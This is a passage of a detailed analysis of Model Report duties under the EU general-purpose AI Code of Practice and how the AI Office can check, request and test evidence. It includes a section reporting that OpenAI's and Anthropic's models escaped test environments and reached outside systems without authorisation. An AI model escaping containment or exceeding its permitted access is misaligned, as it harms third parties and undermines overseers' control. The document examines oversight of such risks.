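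The rules on test results are the most exacting. The Signatory must provide all results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so it can't run ten tests and report the three most reassuring. For these evaluations it has to describe:

- how it ran them, and what tests and tasks they involved;
- how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare across versions of the model, across test settings and, where applicable, with human scores.

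The human comparison can change what a result means. A score of 15% on hacking tasks is worrying if experienced professionals manage 20%, but much less so if a first-year student manages 60%.

The Signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be a "trajectory", the record of the steps it took. If a trajectory materially affects how the Signatory understands a risk, the Signatory must include it even if it was not randomly selected. Five samples provide limited evidence, but the AI Office can request a sufficiently large number afterwards.

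The Signatory also describes the access and resources it gave to its own evaluation teams and to external evaluators. It can instead have the external evaluators send their part of this information directly to the AI Office, at the same time as the Model Report. If the Signatory relies on an exemption under the rules for similarly safe or safer models, it must justify that too.

Point (1) does not expressly require a company to report the statistical uncertainty of a test result or to explain why it chose that test. The general duty to include relevant information plausibly covers both, but a company that left them out would not be omitting a listed item.

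### Where scenarios come in

The Model Report must describe systemic risk scenarios, although Commitment 7 never mentions them. Measure 7.3 requires the Signatory to describe the results of risk identification, which Commitment 2 defines as both finding the risks and developing scenarios for them.

Measure 7.3 does not require a Signatory to print its scenarios in full or to label them as scenarios. The specific item on risk identification cites only Measure 2.1, on the search for risks, and not Measure 2.2, on scenarios. A reluctant Signatory could cite this omission as a reason to leave its scenarios out, but that argument is weak because the listed items are a minimum.

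Scenarios also affect two of the listed items indirectly. Risk modelling has to build on scenarios, so a description of a pathway to harm will normally reveal the scenario behind it. Since testers must match the abilities of the attackers in a scenario, an honest account of elicitation should show how capable an attacker they assumed.

### Safeguards, plans and outside reports

The rest of Measure 7.3 covers what the Signatory has done about the risks and what it will do next. The Signatory describes all its safety mitigations, explains why they are appropriate and robust, and states their limitations. For example, Samwald and colleagues note that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

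For security, the Signatory names the attackers it protects the model against and describes how its measures stop them. If it departs from one of the measures listed in Appendix 4, such as multi-factor authentication, it has to justify the alternative.

The Signatory must also describe, in general terms, the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans. Signatories recognise in recital (d) that the AI Office will treat such information as subject to change, so a developer can abandon a plan without having misled anyone.

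Under Measure 7.4, the Signatory includes in its Model Report any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers, or links to them. Existing confidentiality obligations still apply, and the evaluators and reviewers still decide whether to publish their findings. Including a report doesn't mean the Signatory endorses it. A Signatory that used no external evaluator must show which exception applied, and one that did must justify its choice of evaluator based on the required qualifications.

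Measure 7.5 covers developments that matter beyond one company's product. The Signatory reports anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape for putting the Code into practice. The drafters' examples include a scaling law (a regular relationship between quantities such as computing power and performance) that suggests a new way to make models more capable, a training technique that makes it much easier to spread training over many sites, and a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to read, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it. If a discovery let developers reach today's best performance with a tenth of the computing power, for example, the AI Office might have to reconsider which models it watches.

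### A worked example

Every fact and number in this example is invented. A company considers a scenario in which five competent programmers use its new model to hold a small firm to ransom. Through risk modelling, the company finds that the attack usually depends on one step, getting from an ordinary employee's account to administrator rights. It builds 40 tasks that each require the model to take that step on a practice network. The model completes 6, or 15%. In the company's Framework, the next cyber tier begins at 25%, and the company may sell a model that reaches it only to customers whose identity it has checked.

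The model's measured success rate of 15% is ten percentage points below the tier, but 40 tasks are a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 40 attempts runs from 5.7% to 29.8%. The upper end is 29.8% because a model with that true success rate would complete six or fewer tasks only 2.5% of the time. A model at the tier boundary of 25% would do so about 10% of the time.

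If the company's safety margin covers the whole interval, it must treat the model as having reached the tier and restrict its sale. With a one-sided limit at 90% confidence instead, the upper end falls just below 25% and the restriction does not apply, so the company has to defend its choice of confidence level. It could also narrow the interval by running more tasks. If the model completed 24 of 160, still 15%, the upper end of the 95% interval would fall below 22%.

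Even that calculation accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes that the tasks are like independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

Here is where each part of the reasoning would appear in the Model Report:

| Step in the reasoning | What requires it |
|---|---|
| Five programmers attack a small firm | Measure 7.3(1), by implication, as a result of risk identification |
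| The attack depends on getting administrator rights | Measure 7.3(1)(c), results of risk modelling |
| **The 40 tasks are a good test of that step** | **No clause expressly requires this** |
| What the tasks were, how the company scored them and elicited the model, and the result of 6 out of 40 | Measure 7.3(1)(e), with five samples under (f) |
| The interval runs from 5.7% to 29.8% | No clause names it, but Measure 7.2(1) requires details of the safety margin |
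| How probable and how severe the harm is | Measure 7.3(1)(d) |
| A tier at 25% is low enough to keep the risk acceptable | Measure 4.1, in the Framework |
| The risk is acceptable if the company sells only to verified customers | Measure 7.2(1) |

The missing link is in the third row. Suppose a careless competitor wrote the same scenario and pathway but tested its model on 40 tasks about flaws in web applications. Its report could contain every listed item and still provide no evidence on the step that decides whether the attack succeeds. An attentive official could spot the mismatch, because the company has to describe its tasks, but they would have to compare the tasks with the pathway themselves. For a real model, that could mean checking dozens of evaluations and many scenarios.

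If a report doesn't explain how well a test represents an attack, the company could hardly object if the AI Office asked for that explanation. It is relevant to understanding the test's result, and under recital (i) the Code is interpreted in light of its purpose. A good report would include the explanation anyway, in two or three sentences for each test.

### When the report is due

The deadlines depend on what has happened to the model:

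| Event | What the Signatory owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| It places a new model on the market | A Model Report | By the time of the launch |
| It uses the permitted delay | An interim report, then the full one | The interim report without delay, the full one up to 15 business days late |
| Something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | An updated report | Completed within a reasonable time |
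| It deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update | A new full assessment and an updated report | Completed before the change goes on the market |
| Six months pass, for its most capable models | An updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The Signatory must give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of "confirming" it, which means obtaining the approvals that its own procedures require. The five days therefore begin when the Signatory approves the update, not when the problem arises. The only limit on how long approval can take is the vaguer duty to finish within a reasonable time.

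The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except for any required by national security laws that apply to the Signatory. Measure 7.7 doesn't limit this exception to the laws of EU countries, so US law could require a US company to remove details about nuclear weapons.

### Conclusions before evidence

The 15-day delay is meant to make launches easier. It is available only if the AI Office considers that the Signatory is acting in good faith and the Signatory supplies an interim Model Report at once. The interim report contains only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The Signatory can supply the risk modelling, full test results, samples and external reports later.

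Suppose the company in the example launches its model on 1 September 2026. In its interim report, the company states that the model is below the cyber tier by an adequate margin. The description of the 40 tasks may not reach the AI Office until 22 September. For those three weeks, anyone in the EU can use the model, while officials can read the company's argument but can't check whether the tasks were relevant to the scenario. If the company releases a new model every two months, three weeks is about a third of the time before the next release.

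The delay applies only to handing over the report. Measure 1.2 still requires a full risk assessment before launch. Under Commitment 7, the Signatory also commits to creating the Model Report before placing the model on the market, so on a strict reading the report should exist on launch day even if the AI Office doesn't yet have it. The delay would then be useful for little more than final checks and approvals, though some companies will probably use it to write the report. Either way, a company must finish its evaluations before launch and cannot rely on Measure 7.7 to complete them later.

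A delay is less troubling if the interim report is good. Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed" justification, which a Signatory would struggle to write without mentioning its main results. The delay also applies to updates, so a Signatory could send an update up to 20 business days after approving it (the usual five plus the additional 15).

### Keeping the report up to date

A Signatory has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

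- One of the conditions that the Signatory itself listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different kinds of products.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better evaluation methods, or doubts about how well the old tests predict real behaviour, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

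Several of these can happen without the company doing anything. In the worked example, an outside researcher might publish a free tool that raises the model's score above the 25% tier.

The six-monthly duty applies if the model is among the Signatory's most capable models on the market, regardless of any such discovery. Measure 1.2 requires another full assessment, although the Signatory can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. The updated report must include a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and a date.

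The Signatory can skip the periodic update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk that the Signatory identified. In all three cases, it must still update the report if the justification fails, which can happen even when the model is unchanged, for example because of a researcher's free tool.

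The exception for an imminent successor is sensible if the launch goes ahead, because the AI Office will soon receive a report on the stronger model. Measure 7.6 has no rule for a delayed launch. Presumably the exception lapses once the company no longer expects to launch within a month, but a company that kept forecasting a launch three weeks away could postpone the update several times before anyone objected.

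### Relief for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the next size up) may reduce the level of detail in a Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", but they are not exempt from any part of it. A company with 60 staff, for example, still has to describe its risk modelling, but can do so in five pages where a large competitor might need fifty. These smaller companies can also contact the AI Office, which may help them to find external evaluators or to give outsiders access to their models after release.

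The relief depends on the company's capacity, not on how dangerous its model is. The proportionality principle in recital (c), by contrast, calls for more detail as the risk grows. For a small company with a very capable model, "to the extent necessary" probably means that it can cut descriptions and background but must keep the results its decision is based on.

### Similarly safe or safer models

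Companies of any size can get much larger relief if their new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full assessment under the Code, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received. Second, the Signatory must know enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the Signatory's own models and for others whose parameters and other necessary details the Signatory has. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

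The new model must then meet three tests for the risk in question. First, the Signatory foresees no materially different scenario for it. Second, the model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there are no known differences between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. For the second and third tests, but not the first, the Signatory must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

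For a similarly safe or safer model, the Signatory is exempt from external testing, six-monthly updates and publishing a summary of the Model Report. It must still write the Model Report and send it to the AI Office.

The report on such a model has to justify how the model meets each of the criteria, including the one on scenarios. This is the only case in which the contents of a Model Report expressly depend on scenarios, through the reference in Measure 7.3 to Appendix 2. Only a company that claims relief has to compare the scenarios for two models and explain why the differences are immaterial.

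The comparison is hardest to check when the reference model predates the Code. No Signatory had to write scenarios for a model launched in early 2025, so there may be no written scenarios to compare with the new ones. The company can reconstruct the old scenarios, but it has an incentive to make them resemble the new ones.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after a serious incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. The Signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. During that time, the newer model can stay on the market without external evaluation. The Signatory must still keep the newer model's report updated, and an incident involving a similar model is one of the grounds for an update.

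### Records the AI Office can request

A more detailed file should support the Model Report. Measure 10.1 requires a Signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how products integrate it (as far as the Signatory knows), the evaluations with their results and strategies, and the safety mitigations. The Signatory must keep these records for at least ten years after placing the model on the market and provide them to the AI Office on request.

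The Act itself also requires some of these records. According to the Transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), Measure 10.1 covers the extra technical documentation that the Act requires for models with systemic risk.

The Signatory must keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on particular state-of-the-art or best-practice methods. It doesn't have to gather this information in one place until the AI Office requests it. In the worked example, an official who wanted to know why the company chose those 40 tasks could ask for the evaluation strategy and the record of the decision to use them. The missing explanation may therefore be in the company's records, but if the company didn't write down its reasons at the time, it can only reconstruct them.

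### The public summary

The public gets much less, because under Measure 10.2 a Signatory publishes only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Measure gives no deadline for publication.

A published summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the reasons for proceeding. For example, a company could publish that its model completed 15% of its hacking tasks and that it filters dangerous requests, without revealing that the relevant risk tier began at 25% or that its decision to proceed depended on the safety margin. Readers then couldn't tell how close the model came to a restriction.

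### How the duty changed during drafting

Comparing the published drafts of the Code shows that the link between scenarios and tests was once firmer. The first draft required the report to match what the company used internally for its decision. Some respondents warned that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters removed the requirement, as they explain in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024).

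Under the second draft, the report had to contain "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety claims that justified releasing the model. Each evaluation had to target at least one relevant risk, consider the pathways to harm and use relevant scenarios. The draft also proposed numerical performance indicators, such as comparing the risk with and without safeguards for 100% of the systemic risks identified.

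The drafters had removed the indicators by March 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) says the reporting commitments were "sharpened" instead. The drafters explain in their notes on individual Measures that several indicators were open to "specification gaming", where a company meets a target without achieving its purpose.

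| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for release** | A clear chain of reasoning from evidence to safety claims | A clear chain of reasoning based on the report's information and data | A detailed justification |
| **Scenarios** | Evaluations use relevant ones | At least one for each risk, with pathways and sources | "Appropriate" in number and detail |
| **Explaining each evaluation** | No express duty to link it to a scenario in the report | Larger companies show that it informs indicators for relevant scenarios | Methods, tasks, scoring and elicitation |
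| **Samples from tests** | Not in the reporting commitment | Not in the reporting commitment | At least five from each relevant evaluation |
| **Periodic reassessment** | At least every six months | Only after a material change | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| **Late delivery of the report** | Not in the reporting commitment | Not allowed | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |

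The exemptions for models that resemble earlier ones became broader. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited most of them to "safely derived" models, meaning those a company had made directly from an already assessed model, for instance by compressing it. The drafters wrote that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The draft used a wider test of similarity only for the exemption from external assessment before release. The final Code applies a single wider test to all the exemptions. This test rules out "materially different" scenarios, whereas the draft ruled out any that were "new or different".

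Two of the third draft's requirements would have helped with the worked example. Every company had to document the limitations of its assessment, including the level of uncertainty in its test results, so the interval from 5.7% to 29.8% would have belonged in the report. Larger companies also had to explain why they concluded that each evaluation informed risk indicators for relevant scenarios. A risk indicator, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, measured the model's progress towards a tier. The company would have had to explain why it thought its 40 tasks measured progress towards the 25% tier for the ransomware scenario.

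The final Code contains neither requirement in that form, but it gives the AI Office more raw material than the third draft did, especially the samples. An official can use the samples to examine a test directly, but has to work out which scenario the test was for.

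## How the AI Office can check a Model Report

An official who receives an unredacted Model Report can read it, ask the company for more, or test the model. Reading is quick, but the official sees only what the company wrote down. A request can bring in the company's other records. Only a test shows what the model can do, and a good one takes weeks of skilled work. For each link in the chain, these are the things an official could find out:

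| Link | By reading the report | By asking for more | By testing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Whether it names an attacker, a target and a harm | Which scenarios the company considered and dropped | Whether the model has dangerous abilities that no scenario covers |
| Pathway | Whether the steps lead to the harm | The data and expert opinions behind each step | How far the model gets at each step |
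| Evaluation | Whether the tasks resemble a step in the pathway | Every test the company ran, with more samples | Whether better elicitation raises the score |
| Risk estimate | Whether it fits the stated results | The calculations, and how earlier estimates turned out | Very little about how many attackers there are |
| Acceptance decision | Whether the score plus the margin stays below the tier | Who objected, and how the company answered | Whether the safeguards hold |
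| Update | Whether the company revised its reasons after a known incident | Data on how people use the model | Whether the model on sale behaves like the one in the report |

The AI Office can check a good deal of a Model Report just by reading it. In the ransomware example, where the model completed 6 of 40 tasks, an official can recompute the confidence interval and see whether the company's margin covers it. The AI Office can also compare reports, because it receives one from every Signatory. If four companies assume the attackers are a gang of skilled programmers and a fifth assumes a lone amateur, the official can ask the fifth to justify its assumption.

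Missing evidence is much harder to spot. As the worked example showed, a model exactly at the 25% tier has about a 10% chance of completing 6 or fewer of 40 tasks. If the company builds four such sets of tasks and reports only the lowest score, its chance of being able to report 6 or fewer rises to about 33%. The Code forbids this by requiring Signatories to provide all relevant results, but the Model Report would look the same either way, so the official would have to ask for a list of every test.

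Testing has limits too. If the AI Office builds a better hacking agent and the model completes 14 of the 40 tasks, rather than the 6 the company found, the company has underestimated its model. If the AI Office also finds 6, that is weaker evidence that the company was right, because the AI Office's testers may have missed the same tricks. Testing also can't show how much damage Europeans should tolerate.

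### What five random samples reveal

A Model Report has to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. How much they reveal depends on how common a problem is. If a share *f* of all runs contains a flaw, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one flawed run is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A run could be flawed because a tool broke, the company counted a refusal as a failure to do the task, or the scoring software marked a correct answer wrong. If 10% of runs are flawed, five samples have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one flawed run. The official needs 29 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

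| Share of runs with the flaw | Chance that five samples show it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

Five clean samples therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that affect more than about 45% of runs.

The formula assumes a large pool of runs. With only 40 runs, 4 of them flawed, five samples have a 43% chance of including a flawed one, and 21 samples are enough for a 95% chance. The formula also assumes that the official recognises a flaw on sight. If they notice only half of the flawed runs, the flaw is in effect half as common. At a true rate of 10%, they would then need 59 samples from a large pool for a 95% chance of noticing a flawed run.

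The samples are much better at exposing mistakes that affect a whole test. In the worked example, a single sample would show that the careless competitor's tasks concerned the wrong step of the attack. Some faults also affect several evaluations. If a company uses the same badly configured agent in twelve tests and it breaks down in 10% of runs, an official who reads all 60 samples has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one breakdown.

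The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and the calculation gives it a reason to do so whenever a release decision depends on one test. The Signatory selects the five samples in the report, and nobody can tell from five transcripts whether the selection was random. An official could instead ask for a numbered list of all the runs and choose which transcripts to read.

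### Asking for more

The AI Office prefers to start informally. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A Signatory has little reason to resist such a dialogue, since it has already promised to provide its records on request.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies. That is broad enough to cover a list of abandoned scenarios, or an explanation of why the company thought its 40 tasks were a good test. The request must include its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains fully responsible for answers its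 lawyers give on its behalf.

Those fines are the main difference between a formal request and a question in a meeting. Under Article 101, a company can be fined for a misleading answer even if the model turns out to be harmless. The wording appears to cover only answers to a formal request, so it is doubtful whether a misleading sentence in a Model Report, which a Signatory submits under a voluntary code, would by itself expose the company to this fine. The AI Office could remove the doubt by formally asking the company to confirm the sentence.

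### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, either to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office does not have to request information before investigating a systemic risk, so this second route would be quicker if an official suspected that a model was much better at hacking than its Model Report indicated.

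An investigation of this kind may follow a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, the group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the agreement of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the AI Office can investigate without one.

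The Act gives few details about access to a model. The Commission added more in its procedural rules of 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August. The Commission may ask for anything appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, including the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the company could see which attacks the AI Office tried and train the model to refuse only those.

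With this kind of access, the AI Office can check things that no document can prove. It can train a model further to remove its refusals, give the model better tools, and rerun the company's own tests.

Outside experts may do the testing. The Commission can pick them from a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or hire contractors through a tender. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and must look at any contracts between them from at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for specialist firms. SecureBio, for instance, belongs to the consortium that advises the AI Office on CBRN risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests. The procedural rules don't automatically exclude an expert with such ties, but a company could cite them to object to the appointment. The Commission can end the appointment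 because of a company's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

These steps take time, and a Model Report is due only when the model is placed on the market. An official who became suspicious on launch day would still have to consult the Board, agree on access and run the tests. By the time the official had an answer, millions of people would probably have used the model.

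### Who else may see the evidence

The AI Office can ask for so much partly because it must keep what it receives confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. A company can tell the regulator exactly how someone bypassed its biological weapons filter without revealing the method to people who want to copy it.

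The drawback is that outsiders can't check the AI Office's work. If an official accepts a weak justification, a biologist who would immediately see its flaw may never read it.

Confidentiality also complicates comparisons between companies. Suppose the Commission wants to fine one company and uses a rival's Model Report to show what a competent risk assessment looks like. Under the procedural rules, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, but may not share them with their client. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but it may still prefer to use rivals' reports to find problems and other evidence to prove its case.

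### What the Commission can do about a bad report

If an official finds a serious fault, Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. The list includes measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risk.

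The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office therefore has to test the model before it can require a better filter, and a badly reasoned Model Report is not enough. The third kind of measure is to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets only the general condition that this measure must be necessary and appropriate. It would be strange if the Commission could take a model off the market more easily than it could ask for a filter, and a company that challenged a withdrawal would no doubt argue this in court.

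A company can also end the matter by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. This may become the usual way to repair a weak link. For example, a company that had tested the wrong step of an attack could commit to testing the right one by a certain date.

In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs evidence that appears at first sight to show an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

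Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

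Under Article 101, the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine. But breaking such a commitment is not in itself a ground for a fine. If a Signatory omitted its safety margin from a Model Report, the Commission would have to either argue that the omission showed a failure to assess or mitigate a systemic risk, or obtain the margin through a formal request.

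### Staff and outside help

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU, reported in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the figure when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

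Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the number working on AI safety, though the two figures may not count the same jobs.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much 40 people could check. Suppose ten companies each submit four new or updated Model Reports a year, with twelve evaluations in each, for a total of 480 evaluations. If one specialist needs a week to study each evaluation closely, the work would take about 11 people working 44 weeks a year. Repeating every evaluation would take about 130 people if each one needed three people for four weeks. The AI Office could therefore read everything closely, but it would have to choose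 what to test.

The contractors described earlier make up some of the difference. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, whose tasks include supporting model testing, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Contractors can build and run tests, but an official still has to decide whether a company's answer is good enough.

### The first formal requests

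The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it acquired them. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and saw the process from their side. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

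Other reports from the time support the August date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports Virkkunen's confirmation that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), dated 26 August, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

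The requests followed two incidents the companies had disclosed in July. During a security test, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

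The October date comes from later coverage. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the Commission sent both companies requests that month, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. These can't have been the first requests under the Act, which were sent in August. They may have been a second, more specific round, or October may only be when the press learned that the two companies were among the recipients, since Euronews reported this on 14 October.

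Euronews also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This judgement explains only why the AI Office moved from voluntary disclosure to formal requests. If the AI Office also found the replies to those requests insufficient, it could test the models under Article 92 to check compliance.

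In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen described the requests as covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Signatories also make promises on all three subjects under the Code. But the coverage describes the earlier documents as voluntary disclosures and does not identify them as Model Reports, so the AI Office's reported dissatisfaction isn't a judgement on any company's Model Report.

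On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings could lead to a fine, but would not mean that either company had broken the law. The procedural rules also allow the Commission to request information and test models before it opens proceedings.

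### Whether the Act covers a company's own tests

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which hardly describes a commercial model. Article 2(8) is a more serious obstacle for the Commission because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

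Constantin describes lawyers who contest the Act's reach, and they rely on this exemption. Recital 25 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) supports them, because it extends the exemption to product-oriented testing before the product's release. In their view, a company that loses control of an unreleased model during a test may have broken laws against hacking, but not the AI Act.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would apply to much less, though it would still include the work companies do on models after launch.

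The exemption also ends when the company places the model on the market or puts it into service, and a company can put a model into service internally. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The Commission's view that all versions from one large pre-training run are the same model could also narrow the exemption. If the tested version came from a run whose earlier versions were already on sale, the test arguably took place after the model's release.

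The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach real systems, but this limit seems to be meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, and both companies had intended to keep their tests inside it. A court might not accept that an accident turned a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The exemption is therefore strongest for a wholly new model that nobody had used outside a test, and weakest for a new version of a product already on sale. Which case applies is a question of fact that the Commission can put to the companies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

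The dispute matters less for checking Model Reports. A Signatory must provide a Model Report when it places a model on the market, and the exemption for activity before that point doesn't excuse it from justifying the release. The AI Office can ask about the earlier tests on which the justification relies, including any in which the model escaped. Signatories also recognise in recital (a) of the Code that they should assess risks during development, before a model's release. The AI Office may still never receive a Model Report for a model that a company tests but never releases or uses.

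### Evidence that the company did not choose

One of the Code's stated objectives is "to enable the AI Office to assess compliance" (Samwald et al.). But the company being assessed writes the scenarios, designs the tests, draws the samples and chooses the outside evaluators.

The objection holds for a Model Report read on its own, because the company decides which results are relevant, even though the Code forbids selective reporting. External evaluators are a better safeguard, since their reports go into the Model Report even when the company disagrees with them. However, they can test only what the company gives them the time and access to test.

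The AI Office also has sources that the provider does not control. Employees can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An employee might know about a worrying test result that the provider left out of its Model Report, and a downstream company might notice that the model on sale no longer refuses requests that, according to the report, it refused.

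The AI Office can also check a Model Report against incidents. After the summer's breaches, an official could open each company's latest report and see whether any loss-of-control scenario involved a model breaking out of a test environment. If one did, the official could compare its estimated probability with what happened. If none did, the company would have to explain why it had not foreseen this. The AI Office still depended partly on the companies for this check, because they had announced the incidents themselves.

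The better argument for the Model Report is that it helps officials decide what to check. They have the power to demand "any additional information", but without the report they would hardly know what to ask for. They can use it to request the runs behind a particular score or to test a particular safeguard. The report also commits the company in writing to claims that a later test could contradict.

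To make selection risky for companies, the AI Office would have to check some claims it has no reason yet to doubt. Suppose a company has misreported 2 of the 12 evaluations in its Model Report, and the AI Office audits 3 of the 12 at random. It has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the misreported evaluations. If the company does the same in three successive reports and the AI Office audits three evaluations in each, nine in total, that chance rises to 84%.

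## How developers first responded

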